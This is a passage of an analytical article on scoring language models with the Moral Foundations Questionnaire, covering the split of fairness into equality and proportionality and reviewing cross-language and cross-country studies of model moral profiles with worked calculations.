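| Care | .45 | Care (.57) | 35% |
| Equality | .33 | Fairness (.33) | 15% |
| Proportionality | .20 | Authority (.31) | 13% |
| Loyalty | .07 | Loyalty (.70) | 53% |
| Authority | .01 | Authority (.70) | 54% |
| Purity | .05 | Purity (.76) | 59% |

The original fairness score correlates more strongly with the MFQ-2 care score than with either of the scores that replaced it, equality and proportionality. It explains about 11% of the variation in equality (.33²) and 4% in proportionality (.20²). Using someone's fairness score to predict their equality score reduces the typical error by only about 6%, and the reduction for proportionality is 2%.

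Atari and colleagues call both correlations moderate, though that overstates the one of .20. They attribute the stronger correlation with equality to old items about equal outcomes, such as the one about rich children inheriting a lot of money.

Some of the weakness comes from noise, because the old fairness items had an alpha of only .67. To estimate a correlation without noise, psychologists divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two alphas. For equality this gives .33 / √(.67 × .87) = .43. The same correction gives .28 for proportionality and .58 for care, so old fairness would still correlate most strongly with care without the noise.

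Proportionality has almost no counterpart in the MFQ-1. Its closest match is authority, which has a coefficient of .35 when the other MFQ-1 scores are held constant, compared with .10 for fairness. This agrees with the American network in which proportionality clustered with the binding foundations. An American's MFQ-1 authority score is a poor predictor of their views on merit, but a better one than their fairness score.

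The loyalty, authority and purity scores in an old profile are the most likely to carry over. The last column shows that the old scores explain more than half of the variation in these three foundations, but only about a third in care. These figures describe people, and a model's answers to the two questionnaires may be related differently.

### Two models with the same fairness score

Suppose models A and B give identical answers to the six MFQ-1 fairness items:

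- 5 for whether some people were treated differently from others
- 5 for whether someone acted unfairly
- 5 for whether someone was denied their rights
- 5 for fair treatment as the first principle of lawmaking
- 4 for justice as the most important requirement for a society
- 2 for the statement that it is wrong for rich children to inherit a lot while poor children inherit nothing

The fairness items sum to 26 and average 4.33, almost a point above the average for politically moderate Americans. Because American liberals score slightly higher on fairness than conservatives, a reader might call both models mildly liberal.

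On the MFQ-2, model A scores 4.0 on equality and 2.5 on proportionality, and model B scores the reverse. Neither result contradicts the earlier answers, since supporters of either principle can give "acted unfairly" a 5. Only the inheritance item states a clear position on how money should be distributed. Most people with A's scores would probably object to inheritance more strongly, but someone can want equal wages and still think parents may leave their savings to their children.

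The slopes from Study 2 (0.57 points to the left for each point of equality, 0.30 to the right for each point of proportionality) show how far the political readings diverge. If the other four scores are the same, B's predicted position relative to A's is

1.5 × 0.57 + 1.5 × 0.30 ≈ 1.3 points further to the right.

B would have to score about 2.4 points higher than A on authority to produce the same shift through that foundation alone. A and B have the same MFQ-1 fairness score. The slopes in this calculation come from people in 19 countries, so the result describes what a reader would infer from the two profiles, not what either model would say about taxes or elections.

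### What the equality items ask about

Atari and colleagues define equality as "intuitions about equal treatment and equal outcome for individuals". The six items cover only part of that definition.

| Equality item, paraphrased | Loading on equality |
|---|---|
| The world would be better if everyone earned the same | .88 |
| Equal incomes would reduce society's problems | .86 |
| Ideally, everyone would end up with about the same amount of money | .81 |
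| Everyone should get the same quantity of resources in life | .54 |
| I get upset when some people have a lot more money than others | .52 |
| People who work together should share rewards equally, even if some worked harder | .38 |

Four of the six equality items are about money, one is about resources and one is about rewards. None mentions courts, voting, discrimination or equal opportunity. The three items with the highest loadings are nearly the same statement, so they largely define the equality factor.

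The first list of candidate items included some broader statements about fairness. One was the old item about laws that treat everyone fairly. It did not clearly belong to either equality or proportionality, so the team kept it in the first round to see how it related to the new items, but it is not among the final 36. The revision therefore removed part of fairness as well as splitting it. Concern for rights and impartial treatment, which several of the old items covered, no longer has its own score.

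A model can consistently defend equal rights and still get a low equality score. Suppose it rejects all discrimination but also rejects equal incomes, and rates the six equality items 2, 2, 2, 3, 2 and 2. Its score of 2.17 would be lower than the average in any of the 19 countries in Study 2, where the lowest is Japan's 2.27. A developer who saw only the label "equality" might look for a bias that the model does not have.

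Correlations with other questionnaires support this narrower reading. Equality correlates at .56 with support for redistribution, which Atari and colleagues measured with statements about, for example, raising taxes to help the poor. Its correlation with empathic concern is −.01, so people who want equal incomes don't describe themselves as more compassionate than other people do.

Care scores also correlate more strongly than equality scores with people's attitudes to social equality in general. Calling social justice and equality guiding principles in one's life correlated at .29 with equality scores and .51 with care scores. Approval of some groups dominating others correlated at −.18 with equality and −.36 with care. Atari and colleagues write that people with high equality scores have substantially less desire for some groups to oppress others, but a correlation of −.18 explains only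 about 3% of the variation.

A high equality score is therefore evidence that a model endorses equal economic outcomes. The model may also support redistribution, as people with high scores tend to, but researchers would have to ask it about that separately. The score is poor evidence of kindness, and researchers would need to test directly whether the model treats people of different groups alike.

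### Six-foundation profiles in eight languages

Meltem Aksoy applied the MFQ-2 to four models in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, published in December 2024. The models were GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, and small versions of Llama 3.1 and Mistral NeMo. Each answered the questionnaire 100 times in each of eight languages, without a persona. Aksoy used the official translations of the items and machine-translated the instructions, which native speakers then checked. The models replied with one of the five response labels instead of a digit.

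The next table averages the published scores over the four models.

| Language | Care | Equality | Proportionality | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 3.42 | 2.25 | 2.75 | 2.70 | 2.94 | 2.81 |
| Chinese | 3.75 | 2.42 | 3.13 | 2.73 | 3.02 | 2.47 |
| English | 4.33 | 2.79 | 3.92 | 3.72 | 3.59 | 2.95 |
| Farsi | 3.73 | 2.86 | 3.59 | 3.33 | 3.50 | 3.27 |
| French | 4.76 | 2.58 | 4.09 | 3.78 | 3.57 | 3.29 |
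| Japanese | 4.17 | 2.87 | 3.71 | 3.43 | 3.34 | 3.18 |
| Russian | 4.49 | 2.61 | 4.15 | 3.70 | 3.78 | 3.40 |
| Spanish | 3.78 | 2.35 | 3.03 | 2.78 | 2.92 | 2.57 |

In every language, care is the highest score and equality the lowest. This would surprise a reader who knew only the MFQ-1 profiles of models such as Gemma 4, in which care and fairness are both high. Equality, the half of fairness that stays with care in American data, is at the opposite end of these models' profiles. (Aksoy did not give the models the MFQ-1, so their old fairness scores might also have been low.)

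The averages hide large differences between models. This table gives each model's equality score followed by its proportionality score.

| Language | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 | Mistral NeMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 2.50, 2.62 | 3.46, 3.70 | 1.33, 2.81 | 1.72, 1.86 |
| Chinese | 2.88, 3.61 | 2.56, 3.57 | 1.70, 2.49 | 2.54, 2.85 |
| English | 2.99, 4.42 | 2.79, 4.18 | 2.67, 3.98 | 2.70, 3.11 |
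| Farsi | 2.89, 3.49 | 3.45, 4.01 | 2.42, 3.49 | 2.66, 3.38 |
| French | 2.38, 4.74 | 2.69, 4.02 | 2.23, 3.82 | 3.02, 3.78 |
| Japanese | 2.67, 3.50 | 2.84, 4.55 | 3.29, 3.54 | 2.68, 3.23 |
| Russian | 3.14, 4.77 | 2.52, 4.30 | 2.16, 3.76 | 2.63, 3.75 |
| Spanish | 2.11, 2.96 | 2.37, 3.48 | 2.62, 2.58 | 2.28, 3.10 |

Proportionality is higher than equality in 31 of the 32 cases, all except Llama 3.1 in Spanish. People answer in the same way, so this alone doesn't show that the models favor merit over equal shares or lean right. In all 19 countries of Study 2, the average proportionality score was higher than the average equality score. The gap averaged 0.90 points, compared with 0.95 for the models.

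The gap is probably partly because the equality statements are more extreme. Someone with moderate views can easily agree that hard work should affect the size of a raise, but would need a much stronger view to agree that everyone should earn the same. It is therefore better to compare a model's equality score with people's equality scores than with its own proportionality score.

The models differ from people more clearly in how much the gap varies. Among people, it ranges from 0.57 points in Switzerland to 1.24 in Nigeria, while among the models it ranges from slightly below zero to 2.36. A model's scores can also change a great deal between languages. GPT-4o-mini scores 3.46 on equality and 3.70 on proportionality in Arabic, and 2.84 and 4.55 in Japanese. Averaging the two scores to recreate "fairness" would give 3.58 in Arabic and 3.70 in Japanese. These similar averages would hide the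 model's lower support for equal shares and higher support for merit in Japanese.

Some of the variation is in the overall level of the ratings rather than in particular foundations. The average over all six foundations is between 2.8 and 2.9 in Spanish, Arabic and Chinese, but 3.7 in French and Russian. One possible cause is the response labels. If the translation of "Describes me fairly well" sounds stronger in one language than in another, a model may choose it less often in that language, whatever the statement.

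Another feature of the prompt may have affected the scores. To prevent refusals, Aksoy told the models never to use words such as "cannot" and "however", and not to write negative sentences about the subject. The lowest response option, "Does not describe me at all", is a negative sentence, so a model that followed this rule strictly would never choose it. Llama 3.1 averaged 1.33 on equality in Arabic, so it evidently chose that option there. Measuring the rule's effect would require running the questionnaire without it.

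Aksoy concludes that models adapt their moral reasoning to each language instead of imposing English moral norms. The scores do differ between languages, but adaptation would also require them to move toward the views of the people who speak each language, and her comparison with people gives little sign of that. She tested each model's scores against 100 people's answers for each of six languages, taken from the data that Atari and colleagues collected. On equality, all four models differed significantly from people.

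GPT-3.5-Turbo showed no significant difference on proportionality, but this seems to be because errors in opposite directions canceled out. It scored 2.62 in Arabic, while the averages in the three countries that Atari and colleagues surveyed in Arabic ranged from 3.96 to 4.37. In Russian it scored 4.77, compared with an average of 4.27 in Russia.

Aksoy also divided the languages into WEIRD (English, French, Spanish and Russian) and non-WEIRD (Arabic, Chinese, Farsi and Japanese). GPT-4o-mini's equality score is higher in the non-WEIRD group (3.08 compared with 2.59), but nearly all of that difference comes from Arabic and Farsi. In Chinese it scores 2.56, lower than in English or French. Her table of group averages seems to swap GPT-4o-mini's two purity scores. In the scores for individual languages, its purity is higher in the non-WEIRD group, so her statement that purity is consistently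 higher in WEIRD languages does not hold for this model.

All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are more useful for showing how far apart equality and proportionality can be within one profile than as a guide to current models.

### An earlier comparison of languages

Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues had already used the MFQ-1 to compare languages in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2022). They tested XLM-R, a multilingual model that analyzes text instead of writing it, along with single-language models for Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English and German.

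The researchers calculated a score for each statement because these models do not choose answers. They put verbs with good or bad associations into questions such as "Should I [verb]?" and found the direction along which the model's internal representations of those questions differed most. A statement's position along that direction was its score, usually between −1 (very bad) and 1 (very good).

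The method depended heavily on individual words. In a separate test on film subtitles, XLM-R gave a positive score to the German phrase "Pures Gift" (pure poison), probably because "Gift" looks like the English word for a present. Negations also caused problems, so Hämmerl and colleagues simplified the relevance items, removed words such as "not" and reversed the sign of the score where necessary. They acknowledge that the rewording may have changed what some items imply.

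None of the resulting profiles matched the human averages from Germany, the Czech Republic, the United States and China, even in the ranking of the foundations. Those averages were a rough standard, since most respondents came from universities and leaned left. The scores for the five languages were somewhat more alike within XLM-R than between the single-language models. Hämmerl and colleagues see this as weak evidence that languages influence one another inside a multilingual model.

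Hämmerl and colleagues used very different models and methods from Aksoy, but in both studies changing the language altered the profile without reliably bringing it closer to that of the language's speakers. Hämmerl and colleagues had only one fairness score, so they could not have detected a shift like GPT-4o-mini's between Arabic and Japanese.

### Other obstacles to comparing old and new profiles

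Even care, loyalty, authority and purity, which kept their names, are not directly comparable between the two questionnaires. The old scores run from 0 to 5 and the new ones from 1 to 5. A simple conversion is

new scale = 1 + 0.8 × old scale,

which turns an old score of 3.0 into 3.4. Without it, a model whose answers had not changed would seem to have become more moral on every foundation where it had scored below 5.

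The conversion still assumes that the response labels are equivalent. The lowest option on the MFQ-1 judgment items is "strongly disagree", which expresses opposition. On the MFQ-2 it is "does not describe me at all", which fits both someone who opposes equal incomes and someone who has never cared about them. The MFQ-2 also has a middle option, so a model that avoids taking sides can choose 3 every time, whereas the MFQ-1 has no midpoint and forces it to lean one way.

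The old score also contains 15 relevance items, which Atari and colleagues dropped because they lowered consistency and because some researchers mistakenly used them without the judgment items. The relevance items do not commit a respondent to a position. A model can rate unequal treatment as extremely relevant to right and wrong and still approve of charging children less for a train ticket. In the example of models A and B, the three relevance items average 5.0 and the three judgment items 3.67, so removing the relevance items would lower both models' fairness scores by 0.67 points even if their answers stayed the same.

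Emotional wording can also affect the scores differently, because the MFQ-2 has more items about feelings for some foundations than for others. One equality item describes an emotion (getting upset about differences in wealth), as do two proportionality items (being happy when people are recognized on their merits, and feeling good when cheaters are punished). None of the authority items does. A model trained to deny having feelings might answer 1 to emotional items and 4 to everything else. It would then score 3.5 on equality, 3.0 on proportionality and 4.0 on authority.

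This model would seem to prefer equality to proportionality by half a point, although it supported both equally on items that didn't mention a feeling. The effect cannot explain why Aksoy's models score higher on proportionality, because it favors equality, but it could make their true gap larger than the published one. Aksoy reports only an average for each foundation, so readers cannot check this. Researchers could solve the problem by publishing item scores and recalculating each foundation without the emotional items.

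Two different lists of six foundations can also be confused. Some descriptions of the theory add liberty to the original five, and Aksoy's introduction gives that list before describing the MFQ-2. Zangari, Greco and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models*, correctly call liberty a proposed additional foundation. The MFQ-2 has six scores only because the 2023 revision split fairness in two, not because it added liberty. A "six-foundation profile" that includes both fairness and liberty therefore comes from another instrument, and its fairness score should not be compared with an MFQ-2 equality score.

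## Comparing models with the people of different countries

A paper's claim that a language model has Western moral values can rest on either of two tests. In one, researchers give the model the questionnaire without a persona and find the country whose people give the most similar answers. In the other, they name a country and ask the model how the average person there would answer, which produces a country estimate. A model can do well on one test and badly on the other, just as someone from Dublin may answer much as their neighbors do and still predict accurately how Egyptians would answer.

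### Which country a default profile resembles

Researchers often measure resemblance with the Euclidean distance, which is the ordinary straight-line distance between two points, extended here to six dimensions:

D = √ Σ (model's score − country's average)²,

where the sum runs over the six foundations. Abdulhai and colleagues simply added up the differences. Squaring them first gives more weight to a single large gap.

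Suppose a model scores 4.5 on care, 3.0 on equality, 4.0 on proportionality, 3.2 on loyalty, 3.3 on authority and 2.4 on purity. It differs from the Irish averages by 0.49, 0.06, 0.27, 0.09, 0.19 and 0.11. The squares of these differences add up to 0.373, and the distance is the square root of that sum, 0.61.

The table gives the average MFQ-2 scores that Atari and colleagues published for 19 countries, ordered by distance from this invented model. The last column is the distance after subtracting each profile's mean from its six scores, which removes differences in overall rating level.

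| Country | Care | Equality | Proportionality | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Distance | Distance without level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 4.01 | 2.94 | 3.73 | 3.29 | 3.49 | 2.51 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Argentina | 3.84 | 2.81 | 3.91 | 3.58 | 3.67 | 2.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| New Zealand | 3.84 | 2.61 | 3.61 | 3.22 | 3.48 | 2.58 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Chile | 3.77 | 2.77 | 3.70 | 3.45 | 3.67 | 2.54 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
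| Switzerland | 3.95 | 3.27 | 3.84 | 3.58 | 3.52 | 2.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Belgium | 3.91 | 3.20 | 3.91 | 3.62 | 3.70 | 3.01 | 1.05 | 0.98 |
| Colombia | 3.83 | 2.91 | 3.69 | 3.67 | 3.84 | 2.98 | 1.18 | 1.16 |
| France | 4.08 | 3.23 | 4.12 | 3.86 | 3.88 | 3.09 | 1.22 | 0.96 |
| Mexico | 3.77 | 2.87 | 3.80 | 3.78 | 3.94 | 2.81 | 1.23 | 1.20 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 3.24 | 4.27 | 3.87 | 3.68 | 3.25 | 1.32 | 1.07 |
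| Peru | 3.62 | 2.63 | 3.75 | 3.73 | 3.81 | 3.00 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| South Africa | 4.21 | 3.01 | 4.03 | 3.85 | 4.00 | 3.40 | 1.41 | 1.12 |
| Kenya | 4.20 | 2.88 | 3.78 | 3.95 | 4.07 | 3.58 | 1.64 | 1.41 |
| United Arab Emirates | 4.01 | 3.28 | 3.96 | 4.02 | 3.91 | 3.74 | 1.78 | 1.45 |
| Nigeria | 4.32 | 2.90 | 4.14 | 4.11 | 4.21 | 3.80 | 1.92 | 1.45 |
| Morocco | 4.21 | 3.36 | 4.18 | 4.16 | 3.95 | 3.93 | 1.98 | 1.42 |
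| Japan | 3.03 | 2.27 | 3.14 | 2.66 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 2.04 | 1.23 |
| Saudi Arabia | 4.24 | 3.32 | 4.18 | 4.20 | 4.07 | 3.98 | 2.07 | 1.46 |
| Egypt | 4.38 | 3.56 | 4.37 | 4.42 | 4.18 | 4.19 | 2.44 | 1.50 |

By this measure, the invented model most resembles the average Irish respondent and least resembles the average Egyptian. The table has no rows for the United States, China or India, so the model could be closer to one of them than to Ireland.

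Purity, with a gap of 1.79 points, accounts for 54% of the squared distance between the model and Egypt. But purity is the only foundation whose averages failed the invariance test, so its averages are the least comparable across countries. Without purity, the distance to Egypt falls from 2.44 to 1.65, which puts Egypt closer to the model than Japan, whose distance hardly changes (2.03).

*Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) offers some reassurance about purity. It compared foundation scores derived from the World Values Survey, a large international survey, with MFQ-2 averages in the 15 countries that had both. The two surveys ranked the countries in much the same order on purity, loyalty and authority, with rank correlations of at least .84. On the other foundations, the rankings agreed weakly or ran in opposite directions, and the study dropped those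 foundations.

Egyptians therefore probably care more about purity than the Irish, though the size of the gap is uncertain. The Care foundation did best in the invariance test, but the World Values Survey does not confirm its ranking of countries, possibly because that survey was not designed to measure moral foundations.

The level of the ratings matters even more than purity. Egyptians average 4.18 over all six foundations, the invented model 3.40 and the Japanese 2.73. Removing these differences in level reduces the model's distance to Egypt from 2.44 to 1.50, and its distance to Japan from 2.04 to 1.23. Japan moves from the third furthest country to the middle of the table, ahead of Peru. Ireland barely moves, because its average of 3.33 was close to the model's.

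High ratings can come from a habit of choosing high numbers or from stronger moral concerns, and only the habit is worth subtracting. Neither version of the scores is therefore the correct one, but researchers who report both let readers see how much the results depend on the choice.

Resembling a country's average is also different from resembling its people. A typical Irish respondent is about 2.2 from the Irish average, a distance calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared Irish standard deviations for the six foundations. This is further than the invented model is from the average in Japan. The model is much closer to the Irish average than most Irish respondents are.

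Real profiles give less clear answers than this invented one. The average English profile of the four models in the previous section is nearest to Belgium, at a distance of 0.61. Colombia and Argentina (both 0.62), Switzerland (0.64), France (0.65), South Africa (0.68) and Mexico (0.69) are practically as close, because chance alone makes each national average uncertain by about 0.11. "Western" describes this group of countries poorly.

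### What GPT models estimate for 48 countries

A large test of country estimates appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in March 2026 as *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*. Its authors are Aliah Zewail, Alexandra Figueroa, Jesse Graham and Mohammad Atari, the last two of whom also helped develop the MFQ-2. Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) presented the same research at a conference in May under the title *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*

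According to *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026), the human data came from 90,802 people in 48 countries, who rated statements about the six foundations from 1 to 5. The preprint's abstract gives a slightly larger sample of 93,198. The researchers asked several versions of OpenAI's models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, how the average person in each country would answer the same questions. They repeated each question ten times and collected 103,680 responses. With 36 items, one model would produce 48 × 36 × 10 = 17,280 responses, so the total is consistent with six versions of GPT.

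Before comparing the models with people, the researchers weighted each country's survey answers to match the mix of ages and sexes in its population. Suppose 80% of a country's respondents are under 40, but only half of its adults are. If the younger group averages 3.0 on purity and the older group 4.0, the raw average is 3.2. Weighting each group by its share of the adult population raises the average to 3.5.

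According to Dolan, the models overestimated care and authority in Western countries and underestimated equality and purity in most countries, particularly the less Western ones. They overestimated overall moral concern in countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The Euclidean distance between countries' estimated and actual profiles was largest in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

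GPT-4o estimated overall moral concern more accurately for Western countries, as shown by a map from the paper in UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Co-authors New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026), but its estimates for those countries were still wrong.

In the first of three further checks, the researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries, using questionnaires in languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and prompted the models in those languages. The models still underestimated the moral concerns of non-Western populations, so English prompts alone cannot explain the error.

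The second check used Morality as Cooperation, a rival theory whose seven strategies include loyalty to family, reciprocity and bravery. With data from 63 countries in 29 languages, the models again differed most from non-Western populations. This is the most valuable of the three checks because Morality as Cooperation has no purity score, so the doubts about comparing countries on purity cannot explain the whole pattern.

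For the third check, the researchers gave similar tests to Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro. Atari told Dolan that AI systems such as ChatGPT and Llama can reproduce the same kinds of distortion, so the problem does not seem to be limited to OpenAI's models.

### Stereotyping or too little variation

Zewail and colleagues call these errors stereotyping. Dolan explains that they meant a known bias in which people overestimate the good qualities of groups like their own and underestimate those of outsiders. On this view, a model trained mostly on Western text attributes more moral concern to Westerners.

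A model could produce nearly the same pattern simply by underestimating the differences between countries. Suppose it correctly rates people in Egypt as caring more about purity than people in New Zealand, but gives them scores of 3.5 and 3.0 when the actual averages are 4.19 and 2.58. Its estimate is then 0.69 too low for Egypt and 0.42 too high for New Zealand, even though the model is not biased toward either country.

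Compression makes every high-scoring country look too low and every low-scoring country look too high. On the MFQ-2, scores on all six foundations tend to be higher in countries that are culturally further from the United States. Morocco and Nigeria are among the countries for which the GPT models guessed too low, and they have the third and fourth highest averages over the six foundations in the 19-country data.

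Purity also fits this explanation. Its correlation with cultural distance from the United States was .43, compared with .15 to .25 for the other five foundations. A model that compresses differences between countries should underestimate non-Western countries most on purity, where they differ most from Western ones.

A researcher could separate the two explanations by fitting a line through the estimates for each foundation:

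estimate = a + b × actual average.

If a model is accurate, b is 1 and a is 0. If it compresses differences, b is between 0 and 1, and at b = 0 the model gives the same answer for every country. If it exaggerates differences, as people with crude stereotypes often do, b is above 1. In the example of Egypt and New Zealand, b is about 0.31. Favoritism toward the West would show up separately, as estimates above the line for Western countries and below it for others.

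The line would also show errors that affect every country alike. If a model underestimates equality in nearly every country, compression cannot be the reason, because it would raise some estimates and lower others. The model's own default profile may influence its estimates. The English profile in the previous section is high on care and low on equality, and *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* reports estimates that are too high on care in particular. A researcher could test this by checking whether models with higher default care scores also give higher care estimates for other people.

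The word "stereotyping" is also problematic because the bias that Dolan describes concerns good qualities, whereas moral foundations theory does not treat a high score as better than a low one. Many Western readers would hardly be flattered if their country scored high on purity, a scale whose items praise chastity and virginity. Reading low estimates for Nigeria as unfavorable to Nigerians assumes that more moral concern is better.

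The two explanations call for different remedies. If the main problem is compression, researchers could partly correct it by using good survey data from a few countries to stretch the estimates. They could not correct a bias against particular countries this way, because they would need data from those countries to find it.

### Six open models and 19 countries

*Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (Münker, 2025) compared the averages in the table above with six models, a small and a large one from each of three companies: Meta's Llama (8 and 70 billion parameters), Mistral (7 and 123 billion) and Alibaba's Qwen (7 and 72 billion). The prompt contained only the task and a persona that named the country. For each country, Münker gave every model the MFQ-2 50 times and treated the results as a synthetic population. This differs slightly from asking for the average person, since a synthetic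 population should also show how much people differ.

Münker concludes that models homogenize moral diversity and represent Western countries better than others, but his figures support only part of this. Averaged over the six models, the distance to the actual national averages is 1.57 for the five European countries and 1.42 for the five African ones. The African countries are still closer (0.90 compared with 1.17) when Mistral 7B, which had by far the largest errors overall, is left out. Ireland and New Zealand, two of the most Western countries in the sample, are both further away than average.

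The distances are also hard to interpret in absolute terms. Münker labels them mean absolute differences, which can't exceed 4 on a 1-to-5 scale, but seven of his 114 values do. The values may be sums or Euclidean distances instead. The comparisons between countries and models are still usable if he calculated every value the same way.

In those comparisons, the larger Mistral model tends to be closer to countries where people give higher ratings, and the smaller model shows the opposite pattern. The paper doesn't mention this. The larger model is closest to Morocco (0.34) and Egypt (0.35), where ratings are high, and furthest from Japan (2.82), where they are low. The smaller model is closest to Japan (1.71) and furthest from Egypt (4.79). Across the 19 countries, the distance from the larger model correlates at −.87 with a country's average rating over the six foundations, and the distance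 from the smaller model correlates at +.85. Japan is an extreme case, but without it the correlations are still −.77 and +.78.

The most likely explanation is that the larger model gives high ratings for every country and the smaller one gives low ratings. The larger model would then do well on Egypt, and the smaller one on Japan, only because those countries' ratings happen to be high and low. Qwen 2.5 7B, which had the smallest average distance of the six (0.82), did best on Belgium and South Africa, whose ratings are near the middle, and worst on Japan and Egypt, whose ratings are at the two ends.

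Münker found that the larger model was more accurate for Mistral (a distance of 1.04 compared with 3.49), but less accurate for Qwen (1.14 compared with 0.82) and Llama (2.01 compared with 1.64). He reasonably concludes that more parameters do not guarantee better cultural representation. But if the distances mostly reflect whether a model's general level of ratings happens to match that of the 19 countries, they provide little evidence about whether larger models know more about each country.

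Japan is also a useful test of the two explanations for the errors in the 48-country study, because it is a non-Western country with the lowest averages of all 19 on every foundation except purity. A model that underrates non-Western countries as such should guess too low for Japan, while one that compresses differences between countries should guess too high. In Münker's data, five of the six models are further from Japan than from any other country, and most of them are close to countries with much higher ratings. Their ratings for Japan were therefore probably too high, as compression predicts.

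Münker used analysis of variance to test whether the country in the prompt affected the answers. The method compares how much answers differ between country personas with how much they differ between repeated runs of the same persona. The next table shows how many of the 36 items had a statistically significant difference between countries.

| Model | Items that differ between countries |
|---|---|
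| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 |
| Mistral 7B | 2 |
| Mistral 123B | 32 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 34 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 33 |

Münker writes that most of the results were not significant, but 143 of the 216 were significant. For Llama 3.3 70B, the test gave no result on 13 items, including all six for care. In the text, Münker attributes this to a lack of variation in the answers, but the note under the table gives a lack of valid answers as the reason.

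Only Mistral 7B practically ignored the country in the prompt. The other five models changed their answers, although a statistically significant difference over 50 runs can be very small and may be in the wrong direction. The larger Mistral model varied its answers by country on 32 items, yet the distance between its answers and those of a country's people still depended largely on how high those people rate items in general. It seems to have adjusted its answers to the prompt, but much too little.

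### Other evidence on country prompts

Studies with other surveys support the idea that models reflect some national differences but understate them. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) found that models compress moral differences between countries and match survey data poorly. But *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) cites an evaluation of 107 countries in which telling the model which culture to answer for reduced its bias in about 71% to 81% of cases.

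More detailed personas may have their own problems. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) built personas from cultural traits, such as which qualities a person thinks children should learn, and scored them on the MFQ-2. Personas who wanted children to learn independence and imagination averaged 4.64 on care, and 89% of them scored at least 4. The highest national average for care in the 19-country data is Egypt's 4.38. People who value independence and imagination in children may be unusually compassionate, but that probably doesn't fully explain the personas' scores, because high care scores are very common among models.

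A model can also make accurate estimates about a country while knowing little about it. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* tested predictions for 125 countries and found that their accuracy depended almost entirely on a single number supplied in the prompt. A researcher who puts real survey results into a moral questionnaire's prompt should therefore also test the model without those results, and check how accurately a simple formula could predict the answers from the same results.

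### Where the errors might come from

The most popular explanation is that models learn mostly from text that Western people wrote, much of it in English, so they have less evidence about morality in Morocco than in Canada. Atari told Dolan that models may estimate moral values more accurately for countries with greater press freedom, such as the Netherlands and Sweden. Such countries probably produce more text in which people openly discuss their beliefs. But they also tend to be rich and Western, so the correlation cannot show whether press freedom itself makes the estimates more accurate.

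A lack of text about a country would lead to compression, because an estimate near the average is a reasonable guess when a model has little information. Inaccurate text would lead to errors specific to that country. According to the climate study, larger errors in poorer, non-Western countries could come from either cause, and earlier research had not clearly separated them. The local-language check doesn't separate them either, because a model may have been trained on too little Urdu text to estimate Pakistani values well in any language, or on plenty of text that misrepresents them.

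Chat training is the second possible cause of the errors. Atari suggests that they partly reflect how companies "debias" models and make them suitable as chatbots, and Dolan adds that the people who rate answers during this process are often Western. Such training could lower purity estimates, because a model that has learned to avoid unflattering generalizations may hesitate to say that the average person in some country would feel uneasy about an acquaintance's harmless sexual fetish, even when most people there would.

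If this explanation is right, models should underestimate purity most on the items about fetishes and virginity, and much less on the item about natural medicines, which few companies would consider sensitive. Researchers could check this, and could also ask an open model the same questions before and after chat training. If the estimates were already too low before chat training, it would not be the main cause.

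Part of the error might come from the human data. The main sample was surveyed online, so it probably contains too many educated and globally connected people, as Dolan notes. Weighting by age and sex corrects little of this. The largest average difference between men and women in the 19-country study was 0.16 points, on equality. In Peru, where only 37.6% of the respondents were women, weighting women to half of the sample would raise the equality average by about 0.02 points.

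Religion makes a much bigger difference. Across the 19 countries, Muslims averaged 3.94 on purity, Christians 3.21 and people without a religion 2.45. If a mostly Christian country's online sample had 20 percentage points too many nonreligious people and 20 too few Christians, its purity average would be about 0.15 points too low. Weighting by age and sex would correct this only to the extent that religion is correlated with age or sex.

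This bias makes it less likely that poor samples explain all of the error in the models' estimates. If the people missing from online surveys are more religious than those who took part, a better sample would raise the purity averages, and the models' estimates would be even further off. The effect on the equality averages is harder to guess, because people with less money may favor equal incomes for reasons unrelated to religion.

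The remaining explanation is that the questionnaire works differently in different countries. If Nigerians tend to choose higher numbers than Canadians whatever the question, a model that captured Nigerians' moral views perfectly but not this habit would still underestimate their scores. Researchers who used it in place of a survey would get the wrong result, but they could not infer that the model represents Nigerians as less moral. The check with Morality as Cooperation does not rule this out, because respondents who favor high numbers on one rating scale will probably do so on another.

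Compression explains more of the published pattern than any other single factor, because it predicts both the high estimates for Western countries and the low ones for Nigeria and Morocco. It does not explain why the models underestimated equality and purity in most countries, but chat training is a plausible second source of error. The case for a specific bias against non-Western people is weaker until researchers show that the bias remains after accounting for compression and this second source of error.

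The models in these studies are also old as of October 2026. GPT-4o, the newest version that Dolan names in the 48-country study, came out in 2024, as did all of Münker's larger models. Newer models could make smaller errors if they contain more information about individual countries, or larger errors if they have had more of the chat training that could suppress answers about sex and religion.

Repeating the test on a newer model takes 17,280 short responses, which most research groups can afford. A good replication would report the slope b for each foundation, with and without the overall level, and would compare the model with a baseline that assigns every country the worldwide average. If a model does no better than this baseline, the test gives no evidence that the model can usefully predict how countries differ, even if its average error is small.

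## Whether questionnaire scores predict what a model does

A care score summarizes six answers. Someone choosing a model to advise new parents can't tell from the questionnaire alone whether a model that scores 4.2 gives more compassionate advice than one that scores 3.4.

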